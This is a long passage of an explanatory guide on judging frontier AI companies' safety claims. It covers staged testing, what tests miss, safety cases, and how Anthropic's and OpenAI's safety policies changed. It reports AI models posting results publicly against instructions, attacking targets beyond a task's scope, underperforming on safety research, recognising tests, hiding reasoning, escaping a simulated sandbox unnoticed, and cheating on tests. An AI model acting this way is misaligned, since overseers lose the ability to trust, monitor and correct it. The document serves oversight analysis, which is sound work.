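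Without a plan, nobody can reliably estimate how long the work will take, so a promise of very small risk needs stronger evidence than Amodei has given. None of this proves the work will take many years, and Lifland's timescale is also a judgment.

### Why developers might still be right

Developers see their models first and know the most about them, which is a good reason to listen to them about present models. It is a weaker reason to trust their forecasts about superintelligence, which nobody has been able to study. Having the best information also doesn't guarantee good judgment, as when NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger despite known problems with its O-rings.

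Critics are a selected group too. People who think AI is likely to be catastrophic have more reason to spend their careers warning about it, and frightening warnings spread further. Coxon's resignation post received more than 150 million views. Hearing only from the most worried experts will distort a reader's picture as much as hearing only from company founders.

Some past alarms also look premature, such as OpenAI's worries in 2019 about misuse of GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's. Still, a warning of a 10% risk isn't wrong just because the disaster didn't happen.

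Caution can also be mistaken. If any of six developers could veto a safe step, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one would block it would again be 47%. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people acting against majority opinion have often brought progress, but they answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up the point about progress.

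### Signs of overconfidence

A reader can't measure a company's confidence directly but can look for habits that tend to go with too much of it:

- It promises to stop if AI proves unsafe but names no result that would make it stop. Amodei's promise on Anthropic's behalf has this weakness.
- It raises a danger threshold as its models approach it. There can be good reasons for this, but the company should explain them and compare the new limit with the original one as well as the most recent.
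- It treats a lack of disasters as proof of safety, without saying how many chances there were for something to go wrong.
- It finds reasons to discount its worst test result and leaves its plans unchanged, as Boeing did.
- It expects worried employees to prove that a step is dangerous, when those who want to proceed should have to show that it is safe.
- It answers questions about danger by saying that it followed the rules.
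- Its schedule works only if safety research finishes on time.
- It goes ahead where other developers have held back, and can't say what it knows that they don't.

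## Testing in stages: what each stage can and cannot show

A developer that can't fully trust its own judgment can base how far it goes on test results. Good staged development has about five steps.

| Step | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing smaller models | How fast a skill grows with scale | Skills that appear suddenly in the full-size model |
| Testing the full model during and after training | Dangerous skills and bad habits, while there is time to retrain | Behaviour that appears only in long tasks or real work |
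| Use by a few employees | Faults in real work, under close watch | Deliberate misuse by strangers |
| Use by selected customers | Faults in a wider range of work | Rare failures and determined attackers |
| General release, with monitoring | How everyone else uses the model | Harm that happens before anyone can react |

OpenAI now follows roughly this order. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, describes smaller training runs and evaluations before the company's largest planned run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the later stages into research, use by employees and outside release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Models in training have no live internet access because OpenAI can't yet rely on their alignment. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026 with a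 small group of vetted partners first, at the US government's request, according to The News International's *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting*.

### GPT-2, the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version because it feared malicious uses. It released a small version with 124 million parameters, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, says the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers considered this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

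Four research organisations studied GPT-2 during its staged release. A Cornell team asked people how credible its text was, and the score out of 10 rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated that a working detection system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. It released the full model anyway, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In August OpenAI had written that a partner's findings or actual misuse could change its plans, but it didn't specify any result that would change them.

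The delay also depended on other people's restraint. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

### Gradual release as a safety method

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI advances through a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. The post describes the company's approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history and complained that the post favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

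OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a good example of what gradual release can do. During limited, monitored use inside the company, a model that could work alone for very long periods behaved in ways that the existing tests hadn't caught. In one case it had been told to post results only on the company's internal chat, but it published them on a public website because a benchmark's instructions said to.

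OpenAI suspended access, turned the incidents into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It then replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious breach.

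This is good evidence that limited use reveals faults that tests miss, but not that those faults will be small. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, a stage that should have affected nobody outside OpenAI.

Testing in stages also depends on keeping early access limited. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

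### Skills that tests miss

A test shows what a model did with particular tools, instructions and computing power, and someone with better tools and instructions or more computing power may get it to do more. Companies often say in their safety policies that they intend to avoid underestimating models in this way, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

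The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had OpenAI's models try to break into it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could have improved the result. But the attack was also easier because the network had no human defenders and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

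A test's budget also affects its result. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that in an earlier AISI simulation of a 32-step attack, models got further the more computing power they used, and even the best hadn't reached a plateau. A test with a fixed budget therefore measures only what a model can do within that budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a determined attacker could afford many more attempts.

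The model can also improve after testers have evaluated it. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Ten attempts per version are too few to prove a difference, but the later version also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before.

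Weaker models have been a poor guide to stronger ones here. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed Zero Energy every time, but GPT-6 Astra always succeeded. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber skills were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models substantially exceeded even that pace. Counting how many of the 32 steps a model completes should give earlier warning than recording only whether it finishes.

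Scores can be too high as well. AISI found that every model it checked sometimes cheated in capability tests.

### Good behaviour that may not last

Bostrom's story of researchers reassured by a weak system describes what he calls the treacherous turn. A system with aims its developers would reject has a reason to behave well while they can correct it, and loses that reason once they can't. If the system understands this, they can't tell from its good behaviour whether it is well aligned, because a well-aligned system would behave the same way.

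Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their model is like this. If such a model never fails a test, passing 300 tests leaves their estimate at 10%. If it fails one test in 100 on average, it would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time, so passing them all would lower the estimate to about 0.5%.

The argument is therefore largely about whether early systems would reveal their aims by mistake. Supporters of staged development can reasonably expect the first models capable of hiding their aims to be bad at it. A pessimist can answer that developers might train away the mistakes they notice and leave a model that hides its aims better.

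OpenAI's recent models haven't clearly made such a turn, but they also haven't matched their predecessors' clean test records. AISI gave models a simulated hacking task and tested whether they would attack targets outside it by planting malicious code in other people's software. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack in a small set of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra often acknowledged the limits of its task in its written reasoning before going past them, which doesn't look like treachery. Clearer instructions reduced the behaviour substantially.

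GPT-6 Astra also did worse work when OpenAI presented a task as safety research. It completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks described that way, and 16% in otherwise matched tasks described as capabilities research. OpenAI didn't see this gap in GPT-5.6 Sol. In real safety work, Astra's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to hold back. Marcus Williams, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and that the model may find these tasks suspect without wanting to refuse them.

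A newer model can do better than its predecessor on a safety test. When AISI tested whether Anthropic's models would continue an act of sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.7, never did. AISI urged caution about these results, partly because models increasingly recognise tests.

### Models that recognise tests and hide their reasoning

AISI published its latest findings on this in December 2026. In a test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI found that six of its models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions with its coding tool that it examined, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias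 respostas* (2026).

A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that it would behave differently if it felt unobserved. But suppose a model misbehaved only when it didn't suspect a test, and it suspected a test in 80% of tests and 20% of real tasks. It would be unsuspecting in 20% of tests and 80% of real tasks, so its rate of bad behaviour in tests would be only a quarter of the rate in real tasks.

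A model could also underperform on purpose and so seem less dangerous than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic now builds some tests from records of real work inside the company to make them more realistic. It also plans to keep other arguments for safety alongside these tests, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Models may still get better at recognizing tests, known as evaluation awareness, faster than the tests become realistic. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

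Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team expected.

One experiment measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had solved problems that would take at most about 6. AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Neither result shows how often models hide anything in ordinary use.

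In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, even though AISI had switched off its safeguards, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

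A monitor doesn't always catch more violations when it can read the model's reasoning. In another AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it monitored only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning, Exame reported. OpenAI, which published the figures, didn't explain the difference or say how many cases they covered. Other researchers have found situations in which reading the reasoning helps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

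### How long testing takes

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from several months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3. OpenAI said in an update to its safety framework that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it had built automated tests to keep up with this pace, and still used slower expert reviews to check that those tests measured the right things.

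It's harder to say how long testing takes now. A voluntary US scheme announced in June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. Thirty days is long enough to repeat even a difficult test, since GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. Designing a test takes much longer, and automation does little to shorten that work. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used the test.

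The total time also matters less if testers don't see the final product. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a general way around its safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

One remedy is to run some assessments independently of launches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

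### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a model completes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of such a record:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

At 95% confidence, the tests therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million tasks. When no test fails, the highest rate not ruled out is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a company would need about 3 million tests without a failure to rule out rates above one in a million.

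Even the 1% figure assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 tests are ten versions each of 30 situations, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which would raise the limit to about 10%. If the model fails only a quarter as often in tests as in real use, as in the example of a model that behaves better when it suspects a test, the limit would be about 4%, or 40,000 failures in a million tasks.

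Limited release helps with both problems, because real work is more varied and there is much more of it. If 100 employees each gave a model 500 tasks and nobody found a serious failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to about 60 in a million. If monitors noticed only half of all failures, the limit would be about 120 in a million. A company could accept such a rate for badly formatted documents, but not for attempts to disable its security.

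### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long used them for nuclear plants and railways. Unlike a test report, which can just list results, a safety case must include the reasons those results justify the next step. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. In the discussions before Challenger's last launch, that burden fell on the engineers who wanted to delay. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases.

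Suppose a company wants its staff to start using a model that might sabotage the company's computers. The company could argue that the model lacks the skill to do so, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. METR's assessment similarly divides the question into means, opportunity and motive.

The first argument is the easiest to test. The company has to show that skilled testers tried hard to bring the ability out. It also has to leave a margin for better tools and for any improvement before the next test. But this argument stops working as models improve. OpenAI has already concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the company's "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks, so any safety case for that model has to rest on safeguards and alignment.

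A company can show that its safeguards work by staging violations and counting how many its monitors miss, including when the model has information about the monitors. Evidence that a model wouldn't attempt a violation must go beyond its behaviour in tests it could detect. This is the hardest of the three claims to establish because nobody can yet read a model's aims reliably.

Companies usually combine several protections, and they have to show in a safety case that these won't fail together. If a model attempted sabotage in one task in 10,000, it would make about 100 attempts in a million tasks, and monitors that missed 20% of attempts would let about 20 through. But if the model made its attempts only when the monitors were likely to miss them, nearly all 100 could get through. AISI warns that a monitor from the same family as the model it watches may share that model's blind spots.

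A good safety case also lists in advance the findings that would invalidate it, such as a serious failure that the monitors missed. An outside reviewer then needs enough access to check the argument and enough independence to reject it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board, rather than the developer, should choose who gets early access to a model, so that testers can publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

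## Reading a company's safety policy

The safety frameworks in which companies publish what they will do about test results are long, mix firm promises with hopes and change often, so it helps to put the same six questions to each one:

1. What triggers action? The best trigger is a capability or test result that an outsider could recognise. If the trigger is just "serious risk", the company can decide whether it applies after seeing what it would cost.
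2. What action follows? A promise to stop training is stronger than a promise to improve safeguards.
3. Who decides whether a model has reached the trigger, and whether the safeguards are good enough?
4. Does the policy cover training and internal deployment? If it covers only release, the company can build a dangerous model and use it for months without breaking a promise.
5. Who can change the policy, and how much warning do they have to give?
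6. What happens if a rival is less careful?

The verbs also matter, because they show how firm each commitment is. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company makes a firm promise when it writes that it "will" publish risk reports, but not when it writes that it "will aim" to keep redactions to a minimum or "expects" to keep meeting some of its own recommendations.

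### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and based it on if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about such models.

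Anthropic's central promise was to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. This was a strong answer to the second and fourth questions because it covered training as well as release. The commitment was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite.

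| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if protections aren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | No fixed list of tests; full assessments every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
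| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause; new roadmaps, risk reports and appendix on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | New definition of the AI research threshold; reminder that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trustees can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
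| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold harder to reach; duty to disclose that redactions exist |

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the early changes. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and that a three-month interval left its staff too little time to improve the tests. It said it excluded insiders from the ASL-3 standard because few employees could steal a model and the main biological danger came from many people getting past a public model's filters. These reasons are plausible, but every change left more to the company's judgment. Anthropic made the last change in the same month it first activated ASL-3 protections, just as the exact requirements began to matter.

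### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Earlier versions had combined the two. The new version lists them in separate columns of a table, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations for all developers "unilaterally".

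The policy's two columns, Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans, differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state couldn't steal or misuse it to cause a catastrophe, that the developer's own staff (including its chief executive) couldn't either, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, assess its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding ways around its own filters. It could do all of this and still be unable to argue convincingly that the model was safe.

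Version 3.0 also added three tools for holding the company to account.

The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic describes as public targets, not hard commitments. Anthropic grades itself on them. One goal from February 2026 was to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early. That goal was hard and fairly specific, but others were easier to meet, such as one that only required Anthropic to launch some security research projects, which it had done by April.

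The second tool is a risk report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The reports cover public models and some that only Anthropic's staff use, including any that do large-scale research without supervision. Outsiders can learn much more about the company's reasoning from these reports than they could from a promise to pause. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The current officer is Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed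 its procedures, but doesn't judge the decisions.

The third is an appendix on competitors, which contains what remains of the promise to pause. It applies to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning that they cross the AI research threshold. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
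- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The first promise lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed a year to make its models safe, it would have promised to wait only about three months. It has promised no delay in a close race with one careless competitor, or one it knows little about, which is where the race models predict the most pressure to cut precautions. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and since version 3.1 it has stated in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases.

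### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said the policy had worked in some ways. The company had built better filters to comply with it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic also gave several reasons for changing the policy. The thresholds were much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and developers have stronger models by the time such studies end.

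Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable governments was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said that making ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet would defeat the purpose of the policy.

These are good reasons for rewriting the required protections, but they don't explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because a company can pause without anyone's help. Anthropic justified that change by arguing that if a careful developer stops and others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark also quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic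 conceded in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but it gave up the promise because it expected to need the freedom not to pause later.

Many people had understood the promise as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the changes inside Anthropic, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and expected some of them to be upset. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

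A critic objected in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and told the critic to hold the company to it. Another critic, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked how much Anthropic had benefited from people who believed the promises and acted on them.

Both sides seem to be right about the facts. Anthropic stayed within the text of its policy, and anyone who joined the company or held back criticism because of what its staff said has a fair complaint. With any other framework, the amendment clause is a better guide to how binding it is than anything employees say. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trustees. Anthropic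 must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

### How the thresholds moved in 2026

Small changes in wording can decide whether a promise applies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams make new chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the model has to be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose skills such a team would otherwise need. This is a higher bar, but Anthropic also widened the threshold to include weapons only about as destructive as COVID-19.

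The AI research threshold changed more often. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) counted the threshold as reached if either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI had probably helped to double the rate of progress the company would expect without it.

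Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally make training 9 times more effective each year, a company that doubled its rate of progress would make training 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective in a single year.

Version 3.4 also required progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic had seen without much help from AI. Suppose the company had sustained a factor of 9 a year that way, and progress would then have slowed to a factor of 3, but AI kept it at 9. Since 9 = 3 × 3, the company would be making two years' expected progress in one. This could have counted as a doubling under version 3.1, but it doesn't under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than it was before.

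Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace might well stay steady. That makes sense if speed is the only danger, but if AI did most of the research, people could lose track of how the company builds its models even at a steady pace.

Anthropic made this change when it was already close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought the company might have crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after version 3.4 took effect, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Raising a threshold as models approach it is one of the signs of overconfidence to look for, even when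 the company explains why.

Anthropic soon said that it had met the higher threshold, in a filing to investors on November 10, nine days before its shares began trading. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, since it didn't think any current model had crossed it. The policy allows this, and the approach is sensible because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time that progress shows up in test scores. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the decision, because the company hasn't published the forecasts behind it.

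The decision has few automatic consequences. It makes the company's list of planned work more urgent but doesn't require a pause. Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. If no existing model has crossed the threshold, that duty may not apply yet, although METR has already reviewed part of one report. The two promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing, and neither seems likely to apply with OpenAI's models so close to Anthropic's.

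More changes may follow. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still working out the implications of meeting the threshold. Earlier in November, it was considering a new version of the policy that would keep people in control of how it develops models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The 14-day waiting period it announced at the end of the month isn't part of version 3.4. Amodei called it and the company's other new measures voluntary steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes the waiting period, it can lengthen or end it without changing any policy.

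### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's framework has simpler triggers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open up new ones. High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development.

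OpenAI only studies some other dangers, including models that underperform on purpose, copy themselves or undermine safeguards. The framework sets no thresholds for these dangers, so even an alarming result wouldn't automatically require any action under it. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025 and deals with it through other policies.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the evidence and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision. In November 2026 OpenAI said that the group "may" also review decisions to move a model to its next stage, and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee those decisions. That wording does not specify how often either will happen.

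Outsiders also disagree with OpenAI about who does the testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the Financial Times said OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and that OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed. A framework works only if somebody has the time and skill to apply it, so it is worth finding out whether the team still exists before relying on the advisory group.

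The Critical threshold had its first real use soon afterwards, when OpenAI confirmed on September 1, 2026 that Astra had reached it for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Critical models need safeguards during development, but OpenAI had already developed much of Astra when it learned that the model was probably Critical. To apply this rule on time, a company has to forecast what a model will be able to do, as Anthropic did in November, and act on the forecast.

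OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. On September 1, OpenAI was still judging Astra under the existing framework. Anyone reading that framework now should check whether a new version has replaced it and, if so, start by comparing how the two define High and Critical.

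### What the companies do about careless rivals

OpenAI added a clause about competitors in 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

- it first confirms rigorously that the risks have really changed
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it concludes that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
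- it keeps its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the rival's

The public acknowledgment is the most useful condition, because it gives outsiders a chance to object. OpenAI itself judges whether the other three are met. The last one is also a low standard, since a company can be safer than a reckless rival and still be unsafe.

The third condition is more convincing for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model to write malicious software, weaker filters at OpenAI may add little harm. Loss of control is different because each model adds its own risk, however careless other developers are. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, running both brings the chance to about 2%. A competitor's behaviour is therefore a much better excuse for looser misuse filters than for weaker containment or alignment.

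Anthropic can similarly argue that its models add little to the danger that others already create. If this argument is a major part of a decision to go ahead, its board and trustees must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe how its protections compare with those of competitors and what it has done to warn the public.

OpenAI's requirements apply until it has confirmed that a rival is behaving dangerously, while Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that its rivals are careful. When a company doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which is probably most of the time, OpenAI's rule is stricter as written. But OpenAI can still rewrite it, as Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause.

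### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies' 2025 frameworks differ mainly in their triggers.

| Company and version | What triggers action | What the company does | Does it reach beyond release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Set levels of skill at weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI research | Reviews a safety case | Yes, for large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research |
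| Meta, February 2025 | A model could uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | Stops development; at a lower level of danger, withholds release | Yes, at the highest level of danger |
| xAI, August 2025 | Scores on named tests, such as answering 1 in 20 restricted questions about weapons | Improves safeguards until the score is within the limit | Its numerical limits apply to deployment |

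xAI's limits are the easiest for an outsider to check, but a precise limit can still be a weak one. A model that lied in 49% of cases on the company's chosen honesty test would have passed. Meta's promise to stop development sounds the strongest, but the word "uniquely" works like a clause about competitors. If another company's model already made an attack possible, Meta's model might not count as the cause. Google DeepMind's framework covers internal use more explicitly than the other two, though its own committees review the safety cases.

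California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so all three companies should have revised or reconfirmed their 2025 texts by now. A reader judging one of these frameworks should start with the newest version and compare it with the 2025 text to see what has changed.

### Why a company may have two policies

Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require published frameworks for catastrophic risks. Anthropic meets these duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary policy. One reason is that California law defines catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, while the RSP uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival. Anthropic also wants to keep the RSP short enough to focus on the dangers that worry it most.

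A company also has a less noble reason to keep a voluntary safety policy separate from its legal framework. If a regulator can penalise it for breaking the framework, its lawyers will want that document to contain only what the company is sure to do. The voluntary policy lets it set ambitious goals without being sued for missing them. This can be good for safety, because a company with only a legal document might not publish such goals. But it also lets a company advertise promises that go further than the ones a court can hold it to.

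Readers should check which document contains the promise they care about. For example, Anthropic's plan to log all its critical AI development is in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the company could remove it in the next version. If the same promise appears in the legal document, a regulator may be able to enforce it. If it appears only in a blog post or an interview, it isn't part of either policy.

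## Comparing what companies promised with what they did

Companies can rewrite their policies, so it also helps to look at how they behaved when keeping a promise meant giving something up. People tend to remember scandals and heroic gestures and forget the rest. A simple scoring method partly corrects for this.

### How to score a record

A reviewer lists the company's promises, with their dates and exact words, before looking up how they turned out. The reviewer saves a copy of each promise, because companies edit their web pages, and adds any important decisions that no promise covered, whether careful or careless. The reviewer then looks for public evidence and gives each entry a mark: 1 if the company kept its promise or acted carefully, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it didn't.

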